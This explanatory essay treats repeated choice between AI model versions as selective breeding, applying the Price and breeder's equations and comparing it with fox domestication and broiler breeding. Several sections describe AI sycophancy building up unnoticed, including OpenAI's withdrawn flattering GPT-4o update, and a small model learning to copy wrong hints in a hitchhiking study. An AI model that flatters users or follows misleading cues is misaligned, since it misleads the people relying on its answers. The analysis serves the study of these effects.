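# Which traits survive when people repeatedly choose between versions of an AI model

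## How do people come to choose between versions of a model, and why call it selection?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reach the public as a series of versions. Between releases, a developer usually builds several candidates, compares them, keeps one, and builds the next candidates from it. The company's staff, paid annotators, volunteers on public voting sites, and the product's users do much of the comparing, though the users often do not know they are taking part. If these people slightly prefer some trait, such as a confident tone, in round after round, the trait may build up over the versions, as thick wool does in a flock when the farmer keeps breeding from the woolliest sheep. Faults that the people choosing could not see may also build up.

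### Where the versions come from

A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. The model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI released a version of its open model Olmo 3 after 750 steps of a training run, let the run continue, and released the checkpoint at 2,300 steps as Olmo 3.1. A variant is any version that competes with others to be released or built upon, and it is usually one checkpoint.

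Many differences between variants are deliberate. For Llama 3, Meta trained models on different mixes of data so that some would be stronger at, say, writing code, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Developers also change the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, the scores that determine which of its own answers a model becomes more likely to give.

Other differences between versions are unplanned. Training involves random draws, and a number called the seed determines their results. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained small models repeatedly on the same data with the same settings and changed only the seed. The largest gap was in a Llama model with about a billion weights, which scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of that gap comes from randomness in how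 the model generates its answers. Still, a developer who changes nothing on purpose can end up with variants that differ in safety.

Developers also merge models. Meta averaged the weights of Llama 3 models from different experiments. For one stage of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute trained at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and used automated tests to shortlist checkpoints. It then asked each one a set of informal "vibe-test" questions and chose a weighted blend of two.

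By this stage, a developer typically has several variants of similar overall quality, each better than the others at some tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe the final choice as a compromise across many tests, and write that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide it. They studied Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers, and counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta was testing there in early 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models.

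### One release cycle, step by step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing an update that had led the model to flatter and validate its users. In the previous year, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training.

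Engineers start by testing many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones into a single updated model. In April 2025, OpenAI's candidate changes included better use of user feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Because the changes go forward together, ones that look good alone can do harm in combination. OpenAI's early assessment was that this had happened in April.

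The combined model then passes through four kinds of check:

- Automated evaluations run it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for usefulness.
- Experienced staff spend time talking to it. They call these sessions "vibe checks", and the aim is to catch what the automated scores miss.
- Safety tests can block a launch. In spring 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to follow progress than to stop a release.
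- A small A/B test gives the new model to a limited number of users. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, at preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and at patterns of use.

People then decide based on results that may conflict. In April 2025, the company launched a version because its test scores and A/B test results were good, although some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

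In this description, the final choice is between only two models, the new candidate and the one already in service. Engineers do most of the discarding earlier, when they drop adjustments or checkpoints that users never see.

### Who chooses, and what each can see

The developer has the most information about each version. Its staff have the test scores, their own conversations with the model, the safety results and the data from live use, and they decide how much each should count. Even so, this information may not show clearly which version to choose. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes how the developers of a small model that compresses text for coding agents compared five late checkpoints from one run. All five scored within three points of one another on a main accuracy measure. The team released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed all four tests on real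 workloads, and it showed no structural fault. The team says that anyone who repeated the published comparison would pick step 2,200 instead.

Raters choose between models by comparing their answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor to Arena writes a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and then picks the better one, calls a tie, or rejects both as bad. The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. Paid annotators do much the same but follow instructions. Those who worked on Llama 3 also graded how strongly they preferred the better answer, from "marginally" to "significantly". A rater can't tell from two answers how either model will behave in the next thousand conversations, or, without checking, whether a smooth paragraph is true. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from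 human feedback, that the chosen answer is only the better of those on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Choosing also gets harder as models improve. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs that annotators called nearly equal, or could not decide between, rose sharply from batch to batch.

Users can collectively choose between versions of a model without any of them making a comparison. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each update after launch, Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for seven days. It measured breadth, meaning how regularly people engaged at all, and depth, meaning how much those who did engage used the product.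 Each person in such a test uses only one model, and the company counts their return in that model's favour without asking why they came back.

These roles overlap, since ChatGPT has also shown ordinary users two answers and asked which they prefer. But the developer has more control than the other two because it chooses the selection criterion, the measure used to decide which variant stays. This could be votes, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or return visits.

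### The conditions for selection

Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it with the work of breeders, who choose which animals reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* traces later efforts to state exactly what the process requires. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known answer, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) examines closely. In Lewontin's later wording, individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different types must leave different numbers of offspring. For AI models, the corresponding conditions are variation, transmission and unequal survival.

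Variation arises in the building stage, when developers use different data, reward signals, seeds and merges. They then use the checks and the A/B test to choose one variant to put into service. Survival is unequal because only that variant has successors.

Transmission depends on whether engineers then use the winner as the starting point for new candidates or its answers as training material. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the previous round's best checkpoint, and kept the best one to train the next model.

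Choosing between versions leads to cumulative change only if later versions inherit traits from the chosen ones. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. He calls this culling, and argues that it is part of natural selection but not enough alone. A company that picked the best of ten models and then built the next ten without using the winner would also only be culling. The resemblance between generations can be loose, however, since Godfrey-Smith's account requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals taken at random from the two generations.

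On his analysis, the process can still count as selection when engineers produce AI variants on purpose, because selection can work on directed variation. He also sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, so the word isn't ruled out because people do the selecting.

The three conditions do not guarantee change, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha that a trait can fail to spread even when parents with the trait have more offspring and offspring resemble their parents on average. This happens if the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. For example, a chatbot might win its round because of its warm manner, which the developer then trains away. The three conditions therefore give good reason to expect that repeated choice will shift some traits, but whether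 it shifts a particular trait has to be checked.

### Choosing a model and training one

People's preferences also shape models through preference training, which is easy to confuse with choosing between versions. In preference training, raters compare answers, and their comparisons become training data. A common method is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then to adjust the chatbot in many small steps so that its answers score higher. This process changes a single set of weights, with no competition between variants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares this kind of adjustment to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive.

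Training can produce behaviour that no earlier version had, while choosing among finished variants can only keep traits that already exist. That choice keeps all of the chosen variant's traits, including those that no rater compared.

Real pipelines use both, and Meta's social chatbots show one reason. The company wanted people to engage more, but no formula that training could use relates engagement to each weight. So in every cycle its engineers trained reward models, mainly on annotators' preferences, and trained the chatbot against those instead. They then compared the resulting checkpoints and tested the best on live users. They needed the live test because reward models can be wrong. Nie and colleagues report that, for the twelfth version, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old in 70.7% of cases, while depth of engagement in the live test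 fell by 2.9%.

Lambert notes that companies may use the comparisons they collect from users to train future models or only to evaluate current ones. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a new reward signal in training and as a measure in the A/B test. The same user preferences could then influence one release twice. When a trait grows from version to version, the finished models alone will not show how much of the growth came from training and how much from the choice between variants.

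Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a similar mixture mathematically. In their Darwinian case, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and only selection changes the population. In their Lamarckian case, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, which is closer to an AI model that is trained further before new versions are made from it. When learning is effective enough, the Lamarckian population adapts faster. In another version, each individual generates several variants of itself and keeps the one that scores best on some measure. If the measure is wrong, generating more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. This result comes from a simplified mathematical model, and nobody has measured the effect in a chatbot.

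### Where the comparison with breeding is weak

Breeding is a loose comparison, but a better one than life in the wild, because people decide which lines continue. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes the same assumption in its model, where humans allocate the computing resources.

People usually choose among only a few versions of a model, such as two or five, and twenty-seven is extreme. Chance therefore affects the result more than it would in selecting from a large flock. Singh and colleagues entered the same model on Arena twice, as if it were two different models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them.

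The variation is also mostly designed. Harris contrasts biological mutations, which are small and random, with changes in AI systems, which may have little in common with their descendants after a single generation. He is writing about systems that design their own successors, but human engineers also make large, purposeful changes. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection may explain less when variation is directed. If engineers set out to make a model more talkative and people then vote for it, the vote explains little about why the model is talkative.

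Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model, whereas a breeder who has spoiled a line can seldom recover its earlier generations. OpenAI finished releasing its April 2025 update on a Friday, began restoring the previous version the following Monday, and completed the rollback in about 24 hours.

Developers can also correct a trait without choosing a new parent. On the Sunday night before that rollback, OpenAI had already softened the model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. At Meta, emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the company reduced it over the next three versions by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. Anthropic has trained chosen traits such as curiosity into its Claude models since Claude 3, and researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour,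 according to the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*.

All of these repairs depend on somebody noticing the trait, which is easier with something like emojis, which can be counted. The comparison with breeding probably holds best for traits that nobody is watching, because the developer has no reason to step in, and any such trait in the chosen version can pass to the next one.

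## How much can one round of choosing change, and what else changes with it?

How fast an unwatched trait builds up depends on how closely it correlates with being chosen and on how much of it survives when engineers build the next versions. In 1970 George Price published an equation, originally for changes in gene frequency, that separates these two influences. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* explains that the average of a trait in a population can change because the mix of types changes or because the types themselves change.

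### The Price equation

Suppose a developer has several variants, and z measures a trait of each one, such as the percentage of its answers that flatter the user. Let w be a variant's relative success, which is the number of next-round variants that engineers build from it divided by the average number per variant. The average of w is therefore 1. The variants built from a parent may differ from it, so let Δz be their average z minus the parent's z.

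To get the next round's average, take z + Δz for each old variant and weight it by that variant's success. With E for an average over the old variants:

next round's average = E(w(z + Δz)) = E(wz) + E(wΔz)

Now subtract the old average, E(z):

change in the average = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz)

Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the same as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z. This gives the Price equation:

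**change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)**

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to be more successful and negative if they tend to be less successful. E(wΔz) is the transmission term, the average difference in the trait between parents and offspring, weighted by the parents' success.

Suppose a developer has four variants that flatter the user in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their answers, an average of 25%, and keeps only the 40% variant. When only one variant survives, the covariance is that variant's rate minus the average of all the candidates, here 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. If the engineers then train out some of the flattery, so that the new variants average 35%, the transmission term is −5 points and the average has risen by 10 points.

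The equation needs no assumption about why the winner won. The covariance is 15 points whether raters voted for the flattery or for good jokes from a variant that also happened to flatter. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that selection covers every change that comes from shifting frequencies, and that transmission covers everything else. Transmission therefore includes all the retraining that engineers do on a winner before the next comparison, which may well have a larger effect than selection.

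Harris also treats success itself (fitness) as the trait, to derive a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result in genetics: without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. The rise stops once all survivors are equally fit. Developers who choose repeatedly therefore need new variation in every round, because choosing among near-identical candidates changes almost nothing.

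### The breeder's equation

The Price equation describes a change after it has happened. To estimate the change beforehand, breeders have to assume something about inheritance.

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* gives the Price equation in a slightly different form, in which the covariance is between the parents' success and the trait of their offspring. Suppose that offspring resemble their parents in a regular way: for each unit by which a parent exceeds the average, its offspring exceed it by h² units. Breeders call h² the heritability, and it usually lies between 0 and 1. If nothing else shifts the offspring, the covariance of success with the offspring's trait is h² times its covariance with the parents' own trait. That second covariance is the selection differential, S, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* notes. The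 response to selection, R, is then:

**R = h²S**

If the sheep a farmer breeds from carry 2 kg more wool than the flock average and the heritability (h²) of wool weight is 0.4, their lambs should carry about 0.8 kg more than average (0.4 × 2 kg). As Okasha warned, this formula fails if the most successful parents have the offspring that resemble them least.

When people choose between models, they select on a rating, such as a vote share or a rate of return visits. Part of that rating reflects the model's true appeal, which here means only the rating it would get from an unlimited number of raters. The rest is luck in which voters and prompts were sampled, and the next version can't inherit it. The share of the variance in ratings that comes from true appeal can therefore serve as h². *The Price Equation Program* similarly divides fitness into an inherited part and an environmental part that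 does not pass to the next generation.

S depends on how many candidates there are. If their ratings follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. (A standard deviation measures spread; about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean.) Breeders call this number the selection intensity, i, and S is i times the standard deviation of the ratings. Because i grows slowly, building a hundred variants instead of ten increases S by only about 63%.

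### The winner's curse

The candidate with the highest rating is more likely than the others to have had good luck, so its rating tends to fall when someone tests it again, an effect known as the winner's curse.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows why overestimating the winner is unavoidable. Even if each candidate's rating is right on average, the highest rating will on average be at least as high as the highest true value, because a rating is more likely to come out highest when its error is upward. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on Arena, one scored 17 points higher than the other. Anyone who kept that copy for its score would have wrongly concluded that it was the better model.

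Overrating a winner is a different mistake from picking the wrong one. Berman and colleagues define regret as the gap between the best option's true value and the chosen option's true value, so it depends only on which option the experimenter picks. In their simulations, uncorrected averages were the best guide for choosing, and corrections for the winner's curse mattered for estimating how good the winner was. Berman and colleagues also distinguish picking the best of several new options from testing a challenger against a product already in use. If the existing product is well tuned, most challengers will be no better, and one that appears to win may well owe its lead to chance. OpenAI's last step before a release is a test of this second kind, comparing a new model with the one in service.

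Companies that run many online experiments have known about the problem for years. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied how it affects Airbnb's attempts to add up the benefits of many launched features. *MUSE* (2025), a later paper on experiment design, summarises their argument that a total including only the statistically significant experiments can overstate the overall impact. Lee and Shen proposed an estimate that removes this bias. At Amazon, Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, similarly argues that a company is most likely to launch a feature when it has overestimated the feature's effect.

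Researchers at Meta could check this more directly because the company had run 167 experiments twice, on separate samples. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting the second result from the first. Taking the first result at face value gave an average error of 1.280 thousandths. Shrinking every result towards zero by a formula that depends on its noise reduced the error to 1.121, and a method that spared the largest effects reduced it to 1.012, about a fifth below the face-value error. Part of the remaining error must be noise in the second run. The first formula also shrank real winners too much, so a developer can't assume that every large lead is luck.

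The simple version of their formula multiplies the measured effect by

true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

which is the same ratio that serves as h² above. If half of the variance in ratings is real, half of the winner's lead should disappear on retesting.

### What comes along: the correlated response

Darwin observed that a breeder who selects one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal without intending to. Breeders call this a correlated response, and the same reasoning gives its size. Let y be a trait nobody selects for, with standard deviation σ and a correlation r with true appeal. Then:

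**expected change in y = i × h × r × σ**

The correlation between the rating and true appeal is h, the square root of h². If the luck in the ratings is uncorrelated with y, the correlation between the rating and y is h × r. The winner's rating is i standard deviations above the mean, so its y should be i × h × r standard deviations above the mean.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer builds ten variants, collects ratings and keeps the highest-rated one. Half of the variance in ratings reflects real differences in appeal, so h² is 0.5 and h is 0.71. Sycophancy has a correlation of 0.3 with true appeal, which is fairly weak, so many of the sycophantic variants would rank near the bottom for appeal.

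- The winner's rating is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
- Half of that lead is luck. The winner's true appeal is 0.77 rating standard deviations above the mean, which equals 1.09 standard deviations of true appeal, because true appeal varies less than the ratings do.
- The winner's sycophancy is 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.33 standard deviations above the mean.

The truly most appealing of the ten versions would be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations of true appeal above the mean. Because the ratings are noisy, the developer's choice in this round falls about 0.45 standard deviations short of that, and this shortfall is called the regret.

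Suppose the engineers build ten new variants from each round's winner, with as much variation as the first ten, and these inherit the winner's traits but not the luck that helped it win. After five rounds, sycophancy would rise by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, although no single round would change it much. A model at that level would be more sycophantic than roughly 95% of the first-round variants. If retraining removed half of each round's gain, the total rise would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

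A trait that correlates negatively with appeal declines. Suppose the variants differ in how often they admit to not knowing something, and this has a correlation of −0.2 with appeal because some raters find such answers unhelpful. The trait then falls by 0.22 standard deviations per round and by about 1.1 over five rounds, which puts the model below about 86% of the original variants, even though nobody voted against admitting ignorance as such.

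The number of candidates matters less than one might think:

| Candidates | Winner's expected rating | Rise in true appeal | Rise in sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.53 |

Each figure is in standard deviations of the quantity in its column heading. The row for 27 matches the number of Meta's private variants on Arena, but the other assumptions are not estimates for those models.

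Better measurement makes sycophancy worse here. If the developer collected so many votes that luck no longer affected the result, h would be 1, and sycophancy would rise by 0.46 per round instead of 0.33. More votes show more accurately what raters like, so if raters like some flattery, the developer gets better at choosing it.

The example probably exaggerates what would happen over many rounds. The correlation of 0.3 may not last, because users who enjoy a little flattery may dislike a lot of it. Breeders also find that correlations between traits shift as selection continues. The developer might also notice the increase in flattery.

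### Trait hitchhiking within one training run

Correlated responses also occur when developers train a model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the model's answers. Selection in these experiments is among one model's possible answers, not between finished variants.

Their derivation treats every pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. A pair's share of the population is the probability that the model assigns to it. After a training step the model assigns a new probability, and the new one divided by the old one, which they write as ω, takes the place of relative success. Because the probabilities add up to one before and after, ω averages 1, and the same algebra as before leads to:

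change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

Here s is the amount of the trait in a pair. If the trait is visible in the text, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. Training only changes how often such answers appear. If the trait is a pattern of activity inside the model, training can change the pattern that goes with a given text, so the transmission term can be nonzero.

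They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function does not explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common by shifting probabilities in this way.

#### The table-based simulation

Their simplest experiment replaces the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every prompt-answer pair has a hidden quality, and higher quality makes a reward more likely. Some pairs also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality, then trained the table for 2,000 steps with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

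The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no pair had the trait to begin with, it could not appear. The Price equation reproduced the changes exactly, as it must, because it is an identity when the table is fixed. The experiment is useful because the trait certainly had no effect on reward, so it rose only because of its correlation with quality.

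#### The arithmetic task with hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained a real but small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with about half a billion weights. It answered arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, by choosing from four options. Each prompt contained a hint, for instance that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

The researchers set the hints to be correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and added a condition with no hints in training. They ran each of the six conditions with three random seeds, for 18 runs. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

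The sycophancy test used 512 separate questions, each with a wrong hint. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to it, minus how often it chose that same option when the hint pointed to a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end. The Price estimate of the total change, averaged over seeds, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

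Whether this counts as hitchhiking depends on how strictly the word is defined. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time is a good strategy for a model that is bad at arithmetic. Copying spread in all three conditions where it beat guessing and in neither of the two where it didn't. Hints were not part of the reward function, but following them earned reward, whereas the trait in the table earned none. The arithmetic task seems closer to a shortcut that earns reward during training and then fails when the hints are wrong. Such shortcuts are also worrying, and probably more common than strict hitchhiking.

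#### Features inside the model

The third experiment tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with about two billion weights, as it trained on school-level word problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. They picked five features that correlated with correct answers at the start of training, five that correlated with wrong answers and five that correlated with neither.

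At first they trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so a given text always produced the same feature values and transmission was zero. Over 20 updates, features previously associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall. Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98.

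When the researchers trained all the layers, the average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for the five features that had been associated with correct answers, and 2% for the five that had been associated with wrong answers. One feature fell between the start and the third update in all three runs because selection raised it by about 0.10 while changes in the model's internal representation lowered it by about 0.15. Someone who saw only the net fall would have concluded that training selected against the feature. Outsiders can easily make the same mistake with successive releases of a chatbot, because they see only the net change.

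The Price equation is true by definition, so the close agreement between estimates and measurements is less impressive than it looks. The experiments show that a few hundred sampled answers are usually enough to estimate the equation's terms in a language model, but not that anyone could have predicted the changes. Calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes, not forecasting them. A forecast would also need a theory of how the model and its correlations change during training. The breeder's equation provides one by assuming that h² and the correlations stay constant, but nobody knows how well that assumption holds for language models.

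### How little one choice can specify

A choice among a handful of variants carries very little information. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The maximum information from picking one variant is the base-2 logarithm of the number of variants, which is about 3.3 bits for ten variants and 4.75 bits for 27. The votes behind the choice contain far more information, but if the developer uses them only to pick a winner, only the winner's identity is passed on.

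Training can use much more information than a single choice between versions. In one of the small arithmetic runs, each of the 12,800 answers was marked right or wrong, which could provide up to 12,800 bits, about 2,700 times as many as the choice among 27. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, which could provide up to one bit each. These are upper limits, since many of the marks and comparisons repeat information from others. Even so, preference training can adjust a model's behaviour topic by topic, which a single choice cannot do.

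With 3.3 bits, a developer can settle about three independent yes-or-no traits. If half the variants have each trait, only one candidate in 16, on average, will be right on four. A chatbot has thousands of traits that somebody might care about, so the developer selects nearly all of the winner's traits without examining them. The winner has those traits either because they are correlated with appeal or by chance.

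Chance affects the result of any one round more than selection does. In the invented example with ten variants, the winner's sycophancy averages 0.33 standard deviations above the mean, but it varies around that value by almost a full standard deviation. The winner would be less sycophantic than the average candidate in about 37% of rounds. So a single release that turned out more or less flattering would be poor evidence of what raters prefer.

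Even a weak preference can matter over repeated rounds, because its effect grows faster than the effect of chance. The preference adds the same expected amount each round, while chance effects vary in direction and much of their impact cancels out. In the example, about 23% of developers would still have a less sycophantic model than they started with after five rounds, but only about 5% would after 25. Chance effects also partly cancel across developers. If ten developers each ran five rounds with raters of similar tastes, some would end up with less sycophantic models than before, but average sycophancy across the ten would have risen by 1.6 standard deviations, give or take about 0.7.

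## What has repeated selection done to animals and plants?

The calculations above assume that correlations between traits stay the same from round to round. Breeders have selected animals for dozens of generations, and some kept an unselected line for comparison, so their records show what changed along with the trait they wanted.

### Selection with and without a plan

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder has a definite aim, such as producing a strain better than any other in the country. In unconscious selection, people keep the best animals they can get and breed from them. For example, a man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs with no wish to alter the breed. Darwin thought this habit would still alter the breed over centuries.

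He also described two flocks of Leicester sheep, owned by a Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess. Both flocks descended from the stock of one famous breeder, and for more than fifty years neither owner crossed them with sheep from any other stock. The flocks still became distinct strains, which neither man had expected or wanted.

When developers decide which model to release, they select methodically for whatever they measure, such as engagement with Meta's social chatbots. For most other traits, a developer is more like the owner of the pointers, because it wants the best model available now and has no particular plan for what the tenth successor should be like.

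Darwin added that nobody would notice such slow changes without measurements or careful drawings made long before. Developers, by contrast, can store old weights and run them again. But the last test before a release usually compares the candidate only with the version in use. A trait that grows a little each time could go unnoticed in every such test, and would show up clearly only in a comparison with a version from several rounds earlier.

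### The tame foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. He suspected that the floppy ears, curled tails and white patches of many domestic animals were by-products of selection for behaviour. His successor, Trut, describes the first forty years of the experiment in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the staff graded the foxes. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class tolerated handling, and the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. In later years, only 4–5% of the males and about 20% of the females were allowed to breed. The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact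 with people brief, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

By the sixth generation the team had to add an "elite" class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70–80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against an experimenter. With the breeding rates above, the breeder's equation gives a gain of roughly 0.6 standard deviations per generation. The gain in the invented chatbot example was 0.77, which is not extreme for a strict breeding programme.

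Other traits changed too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes had slightly more than half as much stress hormone in their blood as a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations the level had halved again. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and later by shorter legs and misaligned jaws. Most of these physical changes stayed rare, affecting between a few foxes in 100 and a few in 10,000. Belyaev proposed that the genes behind hormones and brain chemistry also control the timing of an animal's development, so selecting for behaviour also affects the body.

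Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, object that most of the novel traits existed before the experiment. They traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s and selected them for coat and behaviour. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of the island's foxes in his arms, and another picture shows a Canadian fox with white patches and one floppy ear. Trut had acknowledged that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, but in many retellings Belyaev starts with wild animals.

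Lord and colleagues also collected figures on how common the traits were in the selected foxes and in unselected ones:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The two populations differ greatly in white patches and tails, but both descend from few animals, so chance alone can produce large differences between them. Foxes also raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may just be part of being friendly. Lord and colleagues found no data showing that tamer foxes within the selected line were more likely to have white patches, so the link between tameness and coat colour remains a guess. The fall in stress hormones is more plausible as a by-product of selection for tameness, because it is closely related to fearfulness.

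Both explanations could apply to AI models. A shared cause is plausible because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, and Soubki and colleagues saw unrewarded traits rise with rewarded ones in their simulation. Chance probably matters more than it did for the foxes, because a developer often builds on a single winner and any quirk of that winner can pass to all later versions. To find out whether users' preferences are making a chatbot more flattering, a developer could run the check missing for the foxes and test whether the variants that raters prefer within one batch are also more flattering.

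### What high yields cost

The foxes' white patches did them no obvious harm, but selecting farm animals for a single product has done more harm. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed more than 100 references on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows.

The clearest evidence concerns broilers, chickens that farmers raise for meat. Broilers gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams in 1996. One experiment compared a commercial strain from 1991 with a line that had bred at random since 1957. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the randomly bred birds. A cartilage defect in the leg bone affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the randomly bred birds. The two lines came from different original flocks, so ancestry may explain part of the gap.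 But severe leg defects were also more common in a line selected for body weight, where they affected 28% of males, than in a line selected for efficient use of feed, where they affected 3%.

Fast growth needs a lot of oxygen, but the hearts and lungs of fast-growing broilers had become smaller relative to their bodies. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, used to be a disease of high altitudes, where oxygen is scarce. From about 1980 it also appeared in broilers at sea level.

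Breeders selected turkeys for weight until the males were so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. Failure to breed would normally have stopped the trend, but breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. Similarly, a developer who hides a model's fault with an instruction in the system prompt may have less reason to stop building on that model.

Results for pigs and cows are less dramatic. In one experiment, 41.5% of boars from a line selected for lean growth had weak hind legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars. A small study compared ten dairy cows from a line selected for milk with ten others. The selected cows gave 10,814 kg of milk in a lactation and took 66 days after calving to come into heat, compared with 6,912 kg and 43 days for the others. But two other selection experiments found no significant difference in that interval,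 and farm records are hard to interpret because farmers treat their best milkers differently.

The date of the dairy data also matters. Studies using records from before 1970 show little or no connection between yield and poor fertility, whereas later ones report it more often. The cost may have appeared only once yields were high. If so, early rounds of selection can look harmless and give little warning of later ones. (Dairy fertility has since recovered, after breeders began selecting for it as well.)

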